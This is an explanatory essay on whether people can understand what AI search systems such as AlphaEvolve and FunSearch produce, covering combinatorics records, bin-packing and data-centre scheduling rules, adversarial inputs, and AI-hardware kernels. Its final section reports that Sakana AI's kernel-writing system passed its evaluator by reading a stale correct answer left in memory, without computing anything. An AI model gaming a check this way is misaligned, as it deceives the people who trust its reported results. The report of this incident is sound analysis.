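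People contributed more to the related problem of Nikodym sets. In a Nikodym set, every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Again, the aim is to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve's first promising construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces, described by high-degree equations, which Deep Think had difficulty analysing. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces and added some random choices.

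The four mathematicians' version was better than both AlphaEvolve's construction and the best one known before. In three dimensions, it leaves out about 2.44 p² log p of the p³ points. Terence Tao, one of the four, wrote a separate paper with the details. This case passes the improvement test in the strongest sense, because people simplified AlphaEvolve's output and got a better result without further search.

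Good results at every tested size can also be misleading. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for sets of N numbers modulo p that have few different sums and few different products. For primes near a billion, its sets slightly beat N^1.5, the growth rate of the best known construction. Deep Think and the mathematicians then worked out that AlphaEvolve had built the sets from complex numbers with whole-number parts and only small prime factors, much as Paul Erdős and Endre Szemerédi had done with whole numbers. From this explanation, the mathematicians concluded that the advantage came from favourable details at this size and would be negligible for much larger primes, which the scores alone couldn't have shown.

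### Records without a known pattern

AlphaEvolve's result for the kissing problem in dimension 11 is much harder to learn from. The problem asks how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The answer is six in the plane and 12 in ordinary space. Mathematicians also know the answer in dimensions 8 and 24, where the best arrangements, of 240 and 196,560 balls, come from highly symmetric lattices.

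AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on the kissing number in dimension 11 from 592 to 593. Georgiev and colleagues still gave 593 as the best lower bound in November 2025, with an upper bound of 868. They had asked AlphaEvolve for a fixed number of directions and added up the overlaps between the balls. Once the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, a short mathematical argument showed that an exact arrangement must exist nearby.

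The arrangement certainly exists, but the evidence for it is a list of 593 directions with 11 coordinates each. Georgiev and colleagues don't describe any structure in the list, and their method didn't favour structure, since the evaluator measured only overlaps. There may be a pattern that nobody has recognised, or the extra ball may fit because of many small adjustments with no common reason. The arrangement may also be far from the best one, since 593 is well below the upper bound of 868, and explaining it might then reveal little about the problem.

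Another of their results is similarly irregular. The problem is to find how closely a function combined with itself can resemble a flat block, with a perfect match scoring 1. AlphaEvolve used a function made of 50,000 steps to raise the best score from about 0.889 to 0.961, passing the 0.902 that others had reached in the meantime. Georgiev and colleagues describe the function as difficult even to plot.

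Search mode sometimes leads to further research. Its output for the arithmetic Kakeya problem, which is related to the one above, inspired another paper by Tao.

People have also overtaken AlphaEvolve by going back to older ideas. One example concerns the sums and differences of the numbers in a set. Take U = {0, 1, 3}. Adding two of its members, which may be the same one twice, gives six different results: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Subtracting gives seven, from −3 to 3. Mathematicians want to know how much more numerous differences can be than sums, and they measure this with an exponent. A set U that contains 0 and no negative numbers, and has at most 2 × max(U) + 1 differences, proves that the exponent is at least

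1 + log(number of differences / number of sums) / log(2 × max(U) + 1).

For {0, 1, 3}, this is 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079. The earlier record was 1.14465, from a set with about 4.5 million sums and 110 million differences. In search mode, AlphaEvolve found a set of 2,003 numbers that gives 1.1479, and then one of 54,265 numbers that gives 1.1584.

After Google DeepMind announced this result, Robert Gerbicz raised the bound to 1.173050 and Fan Zheng raised it to 1.173077. Gerbicz's improvement was slightly larger than AlphaEvolve's. According to Georgiev and colleagues, both used methods closer to the constructions behind the earlier record. Their success shows that people who already had an idea of how to build such sets could get further with it than AlphaEvolve did by searching, but it doesn't show that anyone understood AlphaEvolve's 54,265 numbers.

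## Packing and scheduling rules written as short code

FunSearch also wrote rules for packing items into bins, and people have explained why these rules work. The scheduling researchers Julien Herrmann and Guillaume Pallez reduced them to a single rule with two adjustable numbers, which performs slightly better. They could explain one of FunSearch's rules by reading its code. The other is only a few lines long, but they learned little from reading it and had to run experiments to find out what it does.

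### Online bin packing

Bin packing means fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before anyone knows what comes next. Assigning computing jobs to machines is a similar problem.

A common approach uses a priority function, which scores each bin by the new item's size and the space left in the bin. The item goes into the highest-scoring bin that has room for it, and a tie goes to the earliest bin. One of the most common rules, BestFit, picks the fullest bin with enough room, leaving the smallest gap. FirstFit picks the earliest bin with enough room, and WorstFit picks the emptiest bin already in use.

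Romera-Paredes and colleagues started FunSearch from BestFit and evolved rules for two packing problems. In the first, bins hold 150 units and item sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. In the second, bins hold 100 units and item sizes follow a Weibull distribution, with most around 40. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum. OR1 and OR4 are standard test sets for the first problem, and OR4 has more items.

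| Test set | FirstFit | BestFit | FunSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

BestFit makes no use of the distribution of sizes, whereas FunSearch evolved each rule on items from one particular distribution.

### c12, a rule that people can read

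Herrmann and Pallez refer to the rule for the first problem as c12. It is a list of conditions on the space that would remain in a bin after the item goes in:

| Space left over | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when two open bins have 75 and 100 units left. BestFit puts it in the first bin and leaves 15 units, too little for any later item because the smallest items have size 20. c12 gives the first bin a score of 0.97 and the second, which would have 40 units left, a score of 0.99, so it puts the item in the second bin.

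If the next two items have sizes 70 and 40, c12 puts the 70 in the first bin, leaving 5 units free, and the 40 in the second bin, filling it exactly. With BestFit, the 70 has to go into the second bin, leaving 30 units free, and the 40 needs a new bin.

The scores from 0.9 to 0.98 never affect which bin c12 chooses. An empty bin always scores 0.99, because even an item of size 100 leaves 50 units in it, so c12 never chooses a bin that would have 8 to 21 units left. Herrmann and Pallez therefore simplified the rule. If any bins would have 7 units or less left, their version uses BestFit among those bins. Otherwise, it uses FirstFit among the bins that would have more than 21 units left. In 1,000 tests with 500 items each, this version used exactly as many bins as c12 in 68.8% of tests and differed by one bin in the rest.

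Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already explained the basic idea when they published the rules in 2023. They noticed that several of FunSearch's rules use the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight, which avoids small gaps that later items are unlikely to fill. Herrmann and Pallez added the exact range of gaps that c12 avoids and the conditions under which avoiding them helps.

### c14, where reading stops helping

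The rule for the Weibull items, c14, is shorter but much harder to understand. Call the item's size s, the space left in a bin b, and the space left in the emptiest bin c, which is 100 whenever there is an unused bin. The code has three steps:

1. Give each bin the score f(b) = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.
2. Reverse the sign of the score, unless the item would fill the bin exactly.
3. From each bin's score, subtract the score of the bin before it in the list.

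The first two steps are understandable. The value of f falls as b rises, except for a slight increase just before b reaches c. After the sign is reversed, only an exact fit has a positive score, and among the other bins the emptiest generally scores highest. Without the third step, c14 would therefore use an exact fit if there was one and otherwise open a new bin, which would use far too many bins.

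The third step turns this into a good rule, but it also makes a bin's score depend on its neighbour. Take an item of size 50 and two open bins with 60 and 80 units left. After the second step, their scores are −33.5 and −10.6, and the first unused bin has −4.1. The result of the third step depends on which of the open bins comes first:

| Order of the open bins | Bin with 60 left | Bin with 80 left | First unused bin | Choice |
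| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60, then 80 | −33.5 | 22.9 | 6.5 | Bin with 80 left |
| 80, then 60 | −22.9 | −10.6 | 29.4 | New bin |

The item and the bins are the same in both rows, and the order of the bins doesn't affect how well the item fits. A person can carry out all three steps by hand without understanding why anyone would pack this way. Herrmann and Pallez say they could get no further than this from the code alone.

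They did get one clue from the third step. A bin scores well if it is nearly empty, or if the bin before it is fairly full. This made them think of WorstFit, so they ran c14 on 50,000 items and compared each of its decisions with WorstFit's. When both rules used a bin that already contained something, they usually chose the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit would have used an old one.

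They then found that WorstFit would usually have left less than about 20 units of space in those cases. This let them describe c14 in ordinary language. If an item fills a bin exactly, c14 puts it there. Otherwise, it uses WorstFit if that leaves more than about 20 units in the bin. If no bin would have that much space left, it opens a new one.

The number 20 doesn't appear in c14's code. The description is also approximate, and Herrmann and Pallez note that c14 departs from it more than c12 departs from its simplified version.

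A third rule, EoH, is somewhere in between. Fei Liu and colleagues evolved it for the same Weibull items in 2024 with a method called Evolution of Heuristics, which also relies on a language model. Its score for a bin is

b/((e^(b−s) + 0.7) e^(b−s)) + (1 − (b − s)/b)√(b − s), plus 0.5 if b > 4s.

Herrmann and Pallez find EoH's rule hard to explain too, but each bin's score depends only on that bin and the item, so a few calculations reveal the pattern. For an item of size 40, an exact fit scores 23.5 and an unused bin scores 3.10. An open bin that would have 10 units left scores 2.53, below the unused bin, and one that would have 30 left scores 3.13, slightly above it. So the rule also accepts very tight fits and avoids medium-sized gaps. For this item, the cut-off is a gap of about 27 units, which isn't in the code either but can be worked out with algebra.

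### Two conditions and two numbers

Herrmann and Pallez concluded that all three rules depend on the same principle, and that it works under two conditions.

The first condition is that few items are small. If an item leaves less space than the smallest items need, nothing else will fit in the bin, so the item should go there only when little space is lost. The Weibull problem has no firm minimum item size, but only 8.4% of items are smaller than 20.

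The second condition is that many items are still to come. If the only open bin has 75 units left and an item of size 60 arrives, c12 opens a new bin, which wastes a bin unless later items fill both bins well. In Herrmann and Pallez's tests, c12 did worse than BestFit on average with fewer than 90 items. This condition also explains why FunSearch's advantage over BestFit grew with the number of items, a result that Romera-Paredes and colleagues had reported without a detailed explanation.

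The general rule has two thresholds, a and b (here b is a threshold, not the space in a bin):

1. If a bin would keep no more than about a units, choose the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, choose among the bins that would keep more than about b units, using FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

Herrmann and Pallez tried different thresholds on each distribution and kept the best pair. The best version used FirstFit with a = 5 and b = 24 for the first problem, and WorstFit with a = 1 and b = 21 for the Weibull problem. The table shows how many fewer bins these versions needed on average over 1,000 tests.

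| Compared with | First problem | Weibull problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BestFit | 2.71% | 3.39% |
| c12 | 0.71% | – |
| c14 | – | 0.12% |
| EoH | – | 0.15% |

The margins over the evolved rules are small. In the first problem, 500 items with an average size of 60 need at least 200 bins, so 0.71% is one or two bins. More importantly, a rule with two thresholds does at least as well as the evolved rules, and several other pairs of thresholds do about as well as the best pair. Finding the thresholds took a few minutes on a laptop, without a language model.

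The two numbers also have a meaning, so people can estimate them for a new distribution. In their July talk *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) suggested setting a to a third of the smallest item size and b to one more than the smallest size. For sizes from 20 to 100, this gives about 7 and 21, the same thresholds as in c12. For items of at least 30, it would give 10 and 31.

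The later paper tested the general rule on several other uniform and Weibull distributions, with new thresholds for each, and it beat both the standard rules and the evolved ones. On one of these distributions, c14 did so badly that its results didn't fit on the graph. The tests weren't systematic, and the general rule, like the evolved ones, is weak when there are few items. With bins of 150 and b = 24, it can use about 19% more bins than necessary in the worst case.

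### Did the code help?

Herrmann and Pallez call c14 readable but not interpretable, because a reader of its code would not have foreseen that it beats BestFit. EoH also fails this test. Herrmann and Pallez also argue that it made no difference that the language model had written readable code, because they ran the same kind of experiments on c14 that a black box would have required.

By their own account, this is slightly overstated. They compared c14 with WorstFit because of what they saw in the third step. Someone without the code would have had to guess which rule to compare it with, although there are only a few standard rules to try.

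They also concede that knowing a better rule than BestFit existed may have helped them find one. They call this an advantage but not an insight, because FunSearch had shown that BestFit could be beaten but not why. Still, few people would have looked for a better rule without that result, and c14 gave them something to experiment on. They acknowledge that they worked much as Romera-Paredes and colleagues had envisaged after the cap set results.

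The strongest reply to their criticism is that they succeeded in explaining the rules. Their account predicts when the rules will lose to BestFit, extends to other distributions and leads to a better rule, so it passes three of the four tests of explanation. The talk already contained most of the analysis and was also milder than the paper. It concluded that such rules are interpretable, adding "not that easily ?" in brackets, and that interpreting them still takes human expertise.

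It came 19 months after the FunSearch paper, but the delay may reflect a lack of interest more than the difficulty of the task. Herrmann and Pallez counted 744 papers that had cited FunSearch by October 2025. Only 91 mentioned bin packing, and Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the ideas in FunSearch's rules. Researchers who wanted better rules mostly ran new searches.

The problem may also have been easy. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on online packing with a known minimum item size above zero, or with Weibull items whose distribution is known in advance. They suspect that nobody had thought these cases important enough to study. If so, FunSearch found a simple trick that people had overlooked, and c14 is obscure because of how the code expresses it. A rule for a problem that experts have studied for decades may be much harder to explain.

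The explanation is also unproven. Herrmann and Pallez describe the two conditions as hypotheses, which they tested by simulation. They don't derive how many bins the rule should save.

### Other kinds of items

A rule that depends on the distribution of sizes should do worse when the distribution changes. Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested this in *Beyond the Hype*, comparing five evolved rules with five standard ones on 6,064 packing problems from 12 collections. BestFit, a standard rule, came first overall and had the best average on all but two of the collections. The evolved rule c12 came second. Another evolved rule, c14, came last on every collection, and its overall excess was almost 20 times BestFit's. EoH, also evolved, was not the best on any collection.

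Herrmann and Pallez's account suggests why c12 did so much better than c14. Some of the test problems have bins that hold a million units or more, where almost any item leaves more than 21 units free. Almost every bin then scores 0.99, and c12 takes the earliest one, as does FirstFit, a decent general rule. c14 instead behaves something like WorstFit, which also did poorly in these tests, and it opens additional bins.

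Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the evolved rules by adjusting the numbers in their code with a standard tuning program. This changed the overall results very little, but on OR4 it made c12 much worse, raising its excess from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly more than BestFit's 4.94%. The tuning program had about 20 numbers to adjust and only five sample problems to work with. Herrmann and Pallez had worked out that two thresholds were enough, so they could try many pairs.

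### A scheduling rule in Google's data centres

One evolved rule has been in daily use at a very large scale in Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Borg has to consider both processor capacity and memory. If jobs use up a machine's processors while most of its memory is free, that memory is stranded, because no further job can run there. The rule, found by an early version of AlphaEvolve, reduces this waste.

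For each machine, let u be the share of its free processor capacity that the new job would take, and v the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(u + v + v/u + u/v),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to Borg's other objectives.

The first two terms, u + v, lower the score of machines on which the job would take up much of the free space. The last two, v/u + u/v, depend only on the balance between processors and memory. They add up to 2 when u and v are equal, and to more the further apart they are. The table shows the scores for a job that needs 4 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory:

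| Free on the machine | u | v | Score | Free afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 processors, 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 36 processors, 72 GB |
| 8 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 4 processors, 8 GB |
| 5 processors, 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.125 | −7.5 | 1 processor, 56 GB |

The third machine would be left with 56 gigabytes that almost no job could use, and most of its low score comes from the balance terms. Because u and v are shares, the rule also works the same way on machines of any size, whereas c12's thresholds make sense only for bins of about 150 units.

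The first two terms are harder to justify. An exact fit, with u = v = 1, scores −4, worse than either of the balanced machines in the table. The rule therefore spreads jobs out, the opposite of what BestFit does. AlphaEvolve's developers don't say why this helps. A reader can see how the formula avoids stranded resources, but probably wouldn't have guessed that it beats Google's previous rule.

Google's engineers had other reasons to trust the rule. They tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen. The rule also can't assign a job to a machine that can't run it, because it ranks only machines that Borg has already approved. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

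The developers say they chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network, partly because a formula is easy to deploy and engineers can read it, debug it and predict what it will do. They also say the formula performed better. However, Google doesn't insist on readable rules for its scheduler. Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes how engineers built a learned model directly into Borg, where a prediction typically takes 9 microseconds.

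AlphaEvolve has continued to produce rules for Google's infrastructure. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that it had found better policies for deciding what to keep in a cache and had improved the rules that Spanner, Google's database system, uses to reorganise stored data. The Spanner change reduced the amount of data written, relative to what users asked to store, by 20%. The announcement doesn't include either set of rules, so outsiders can't judge how easy they are to understand.

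### Bad inputs for good rules

FunSearch has also helped people understand standard rules by finding inputs on which those rules do badly. Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues studied four standard algorithms this way in *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026). FunSearch wrote programs that generate inputs, and the evaluator scored how badly the algorithm did on them. The researchers then simplified the best programs by hand, removing parts that didn't affect the score and replacing lists of similar numbers with one repeated number. Finally, they tried to prove something about what remained.

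The result for BestFit is the easiest to follow. Someone chooses the sizes of the items to make BestFit do as badly as possible, but the items arrive in random order. Researchers already knew of a case in which BestFit uses 1.3 times as many bins as necessary on average.

The master's thesis *Using LLMs To Construct Adversarial Instances in Combinatorial Optimization* (Nikoleit, 2025) includes the proofs and the program FunSearch found. For bins of capacity 1, the program produces seven items of size 0.114, five of 0.08, one of 0.2 and one of 0.6. On these items, BestFit needs almost 1.5 times as many bins as necessary. The researchers dropped the last two items and enlarged the others, so that seven items of 1/7 fill one bin and five of 1/5 fill another.

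They then found a general pattern. For any whole number m, take m items of size m + 1 and m + 1 items of size m, with bins of capacity m(m + 1). For m = 2, the sizes are 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and the bins hold 6. Two bins are enough, one for the 3s and one for the 2s. But if the items arrive in the order 3, 2, 3, 2, 2, BestFit puts a 3 and a 2 in each of the first two bins and needs a third bin for the last 2.

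This happens because m and m + 1 have no common factor, so a bin that contains both sizes can never be exactly full. The best packing exactly fills two bins, so any mixed bin makes a third necessary. BestFit avoids mixing only if the first m items to arrive all have the same size. Its chance of finding the best packing is at most 2/(m + 2), so the average number of bins is at least 3/2 − 1/(m + 2) times the minimum. This lower bound approaches 1.5 times the minimum as m grows.

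The proof takes about a page and explains exactly what goes wrong. It covers only cases where two bins are enough, so it doesn't show that BestFit uses 1.5 times as many bins as necessary on long lists of items. The thesis says that 1.5 is the exact worst case, based on an upper limit from 1996, but Nikoleit and colleagues later gave the known upper limit as 1.7.

The table shows how much the search and the people each contributed. Higher numbers mean worse performance. Local search is an ordinary search over lists of numbers.

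| Algorithm | Known before | Local search | FunSearch | After work by hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BestFit in random order | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 |
| Nemhauser–Ullmann, for packing a knapsack | 2 | 1.93 | 646.92 | Grows faster than any power of the number of items |
| Hierarchical clustering | 1 | 1.36 | 1.538 | 1.618 |
| Iterative rounding, for placing fuel along a route | 2 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 |

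For BestFit, local search came close to FunSearch's score, but the best input it found was a list of 13 unrelated numbers, and the researchers could learn nothing from it. FunSearch's program had groups of equal items, which suggested the proof. The researchers proved their results for the first three algorithms. For the fourth, Nikoleit found no proof and relied on computed examples. These examples refute a conjecture that the algorithm is never worse than twice the optimum, but they don't establish how bad it can get.

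In the knapsack problem, a lower-scoring program was more useful than the highest-scoring one. The Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm adds items one by one and keeps a list of the best trade-offs between weight and profit. Researchers wanted to know whether this list can be much longer partway through than at the end. In a run with a faulty evaluator, FunSearch found an input for which the ratio of these lengths was only about 5.8. The researchers simplified this input step by step until they could prove that the ratio can grow faster than any power of the number of items. After they fixed the evaluator, FunSearch found the input with a ratio of 647, but its structure was too messy for them to prove a similar result.

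They later found a stronger argument without FunSearch. In one example with five items, the list has nine entries after the fourth item and eight after the fifth. We can add a copy of all five items, with weights and profits so much larger that the two sets don't affect each other, and leave both fifth items until last. The lengths multiply, so the list has 81 entries before the last two items and 64 at the end. With k copies, the ratio between these two lengths is (9/8)ᵏ, which grows exponentially. They then used FunSearch again, and it found better small examples to copy.

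These are selected successes. Nikoleit lists other problems on which the method made no progress, and some of FunSearch's programs produced numbers that looked random. Even so, bad inputs are easier to explain than good packing rules, because one family of inputs can prove how badly a rule may perform, while a rule's good results are an average over many random inputs.

### Explanations written by language models

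Some researchers want language models to write the explanations too. *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) covers rules for scheduling factory jobs, which an older evolutionary method builds as nested formulas that can grow too large for people to follow. A language model studies good rules, suggests starting points for new searches, and describes the final rule in ordinary language. Xu and colleagues say these descriptions make the rules more transparent and increase trust in them.

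Someone still has to compare a language model's description with what the rule does. Herrmann and Pallez tested their own explanation of c12 by turning it into a separate program, running it on the same items as the original and counting how often the results differed. Researchers could test a language model's description the same way, and one too vague to turn into a program would fail.

Verbal descriptions of these rules can be too vague. The method that produced EoH evolves a verbal description of each rule alongside its code. Sim and colleagues summarise the winning rule as a combination of a utilisation ratio, a dynamic adjustment and an exponentially decaying factor. This summary accurately lists the formula's parts, but nobody could use it to predict that the rule will put an item of size 40 into a new bin when the only open bin would have 10 units left after taking it.

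Language models also write comments in the programs they produce, and readers can check some of these against the numbers. In the program that generates bad inputs for BestFit, a comment correctly describes the code as splitting one item into seven smaller ones and another into five. A comment in one of the knapsack programs misleadingly describes 15 items as having "near-identical profit-to-weight ratios", when the ratios range from 2.0 to about 2.4. Each item's profit exceeds its weight by exactly 50, a pattern the researchers used when they rewrote the program by hand.

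## Kernels and circuits for AI hardware

People know exactly what an evolved kernel computes, because they choose the operation before the search starts. Explaining why one kernel runs faster than another that gives the same answers is harder. When researchers have published a kernel with measurements, the speedup has mostly come from familiar techniques. But Google's white paper on AlphaEvolve doesn't include the code for the two kernels that AlphaEvolve sped up for Google's own AI models, or explain why they run faster, so outsiders can't judge how well anyone understands them.

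A kernel is a small routine that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or a TPU, Google's AI chip. Training a large model runs the same few kernels over and over, so making one slightly faster can save a lot of money.

### Why kernels use tiles

The arithmetic units on an AI chip work on numbers held in a small, fast memory beside them. Most of the data sits in a larger, much slower main memory. A kernel's speed therefore depends on how often it has to fetch the same number again from main memory.

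Suppose a kernel multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices, A and B. Each of the 16 entries in the product depends on one row of A and one column of B. If the kernel computes the entries one at a time, it fetches eight numbers for each, or 128 in total. The kernel could instead divide the matrices into 2 × 2 tiles. To compute the top-left tile of the product, it fetches two tiles of A and two of B, which hold 16 numbers, and uses each number twice. All four tiles of the product take 4 × 16 = 64 fetches. Both methods do 64 multiplications, but tiling moves half as much data.

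Doubling the width of the tiles halves the fetching again. In Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the developers of a set of kernel-writing tasks work out the limits for two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. At the memory speed they give, fetching the inputs would take this long:

| Tile width | Data fetched | Time to fetch it |
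| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no tiling) | 275 GB | 82 ms |
| 128 | 2.1 GB | 0.64 ms |
| 1,024 | 0.27 GB | 0.08 ms |

These figures ignore the caches between main memory and the arithmetic units, which help in practice. Still, without tiling, the chip would spend almost all its time waiting for data.

The largest tiles aren't always the best. Three tiles of width 1,024 take up about 6 megabytes, but the fast memory beside each group of arithmetic units on the H100 holds a few hundred kilobytes. Tiles also have to suit the matrix. If a matrix has 130 rows and the tiles have 128, the kernel needs a second row of tiles that is almost empty, and nearly half its work is wasted. According to Novikov and colleagues, a good choice also depends on the shapes the multiplication unit handles most efficiently, the memory requirements of the surrounding operations, any extra steps built into the kernel, and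 details of the compiler.

Mathematics alone cannot explain why a kernel is fast. The explanation may change with the chip, as it did for the matrix multiplication schemes that AlphaTensor tuned for particular processors.

### Two kernels and a circuit from AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Novikov and colleagues described three uses of AlphaEvolve on the software and hardware that run Google's AI models.

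Google trains its Gemini models with a matrix multiplication kernel that has to handle many matrix shapes. Engineers had written a rule by hand for choosing the kernel's tile sizes, and AlphaEvolve evolved a replacement by timing candidates on real TPUs. The researchers collected shapes from the kernel's users, ran the search on half of them and tested the finished rule on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%, which suggests that the kernel had taken up roughly 5% of the training time. The search took days, whereas engineers had needed months.

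AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different parts of a text. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel designed by people, computes attention tile by tile. For one important model that Google runs on GPUs, AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate code that Google's compiler, XLA, generates from the kernel's source code, rather than the source code itself. The kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and outputs became 15% faster.

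AlphaEvolve was also used to try to reduce the area and power consumption of an arithmetic circuit inside the TPU's matrix multiplication unit without changing what the circuit does. Engineers describe such circuits in a language called Verilog, and they had already optimised this one heavily.

| Output | Check on correctness | Human review | Published reason for the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
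| Rule for tile sizes | The rule can't alter the kernel's mathematical operation | None mentioned | None |
| FlashAttention code | Comparison with the original on random inputs | Experts confirmed that the final code is correct for every input | None |
| TPU circuit | Unspecified "robust verification methods" | TPU designers confirmed that it is correct | Some bits were unnecessary |

The white paper prints the data-centre scheduling rule in full but none of these three outputs.

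The test on unseen shapes shows that the tile rule generalises, but it doesn't explain why. People can also choose tiles by reasoning. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a solver for Huawei's Ascend chips that picks tile sizes within stated limits, such as the capacity of each memory and how the chip can divide the work. With no other change, the solver cut the time for common matrix multiplications by 6.55%, a gain that follows from those limits. AlphaEvolve's larger gain may follow from similar limits, but only someone with the rule could check.

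For FlashAttention, AlphaEvolve changed intermediate code that, according to Novikov and colleagues, exists for debugging and that developers aren't meant to edit. Yet experts confirmed that the new version is correct for all possible inputs, so they must have followed the code closely. They may well also know why it is faster, but the white paper doesn't name any of the changes.

Only the circuit change comes with an explanation. A simple example shows how such a saving can arise. Two numbers from 0 to 255 add up to at most 510, which fits into nine binary digits. If a circuit has ten digits for the sum, the tenth is always 0, and engineers can remove it without changing any answer. Novikov and colleagues say that Google's standard design software later found the same improvement independently. This makes AlphaEvolve's contribution smaller, but it also means that an ordinary, rule-based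 tool can derive this kind of change.

In a May 2026 announcement by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team, Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, calls one of AlphaEvolve's circuits "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the next generation of TPUs. He doesn't say whether this is the circuit Google described earlier or a newer one, and he doesn't explain why it works. By then, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design.

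### Kernels with published reasons

AlphaEvolve's best-documented kernels are for encryption. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, worked on a kind of encryption that lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. The calculations are very slow, so faster kernels matter. After a day of searching on 100 TPU chips, the central operation of one encryption scheme took about 4 milliseconds instead of 10. The researchers trace the gain to three changes and link each to a public code change in Jaxite, an open-source Google library:

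| Change | Time before | Time after | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run eight rounds of a loop together | 10 ms | 7.8 ms | The rounds can share parameters that the chip used to load repeatedly |
| Split a large array in half | 7.8 ms | 6.3 ms | The chip can load one half while it computes with the other |
| Remove a conversion between number formats | 6.3 ms | 3.5 ms | The numbers are too small to need it |

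To illustrate the second change, suppose that loading an array takes 2 milliseconds and computing with it takes another 2. Done one after the other, the two steps take 4 milliseconds. With the array split in half, the chip loads the first half, loads the second while computing with the first, and then computes with the second. Each of these three stages takes 1 millisecond, so the total is 3 milliseconds.

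The third change depends on the fact that the numbers in question in the encryption scheme always lie between 0 and 255. The TPU's 16-bit format, bfloat16, has eight significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 256 exactly. The title of the code change describes the saving a little differently, as using one bfloat16 number where the old code used four. This fits the same explanation, because a 32-bit whole number consists of four 8-bit pieces, and three of them are always zero if the number never exceeds 255.

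These reasons pass the derivation test and also lead to predictions. The first change should stop helping when the shared parameters, which take up 3.51 megabytes, no longer fit in the chip's fast memory. The third should cause rounding errors if someone changes the scheme so that the numbers exceed 256.

The explanations for the other scheme's gains are weaker. One of its operations became 1.31 times as fast, and Gorantala and colleagues attribute this mainly to splitting an array in two, which led the compiler to use the chip's registers better during one stage. That stage's share of the total time fell from 12% to 4%. But the whole operation went from 4,854 to 3,714 microseconds, so by these figures the stage saved only about 430 of the 1,140 microseconds, and most of the saving must have come from elsewhere. In the paper's text, they attribute a second operation's gain to the reuse of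 parameters, but in the table of results they attribute it to the choice of tiles.

Even the good explanations are partly due to how the researchers set up the search, because a search directed towards known techniques tends to return results they recognise. They gave AlphaEvolve expert code to start from and steered it away from inventing new algorithms. One of their standard prompts asked for a new way to hide memory delays behind computation, which is what splitting the array does.

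A programmer reviews the best program before merging it into the Jaxite library. The researchers describe this review as a bottleneck and would like software to take over part of it. Several of them also wrote Jaxite, so theirs is not an outside opinion.

### Sakana AI's CUDA kernels

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a search system that uses language models to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming GPUs. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, quotes the company's claim that these kernels ran up to 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, the standard library for building AI models. But Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, and that the median speed-up on those tasks was only 1.52 times.

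Within days, users of the social network X had found problems in the fastest kernels. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speed-up, and that Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found the code "wrong in [a] subtle way". Another user examined and tested several kernels and found that the system had discovered a memory exploit in the evaluator that let it avoid the correctness check.

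The Stanford lab describes a common trick of this type. The evaluator runs PyTorch's version first, which leaves the correct answer in memory. It then runs the new kernel and looks for the output in the same place. A kernel that does nothing passes, because the evaluator finds the old answer there. Such a kernel is also extremely fast, so the search keeps it. The scores can't reveal the problem because the trick improves them, but anyone who reads the kernel can see that it never computes the answer.

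Sakana acknowledged the flaw and fixed the evaluator. It said publicly that the exploit worked "in a number of cases" (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*), while Lange, Prasad and colleagues wrote "a small percentage of cases" in their report. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha expected the real improvement to be closer to 10% to 100%.

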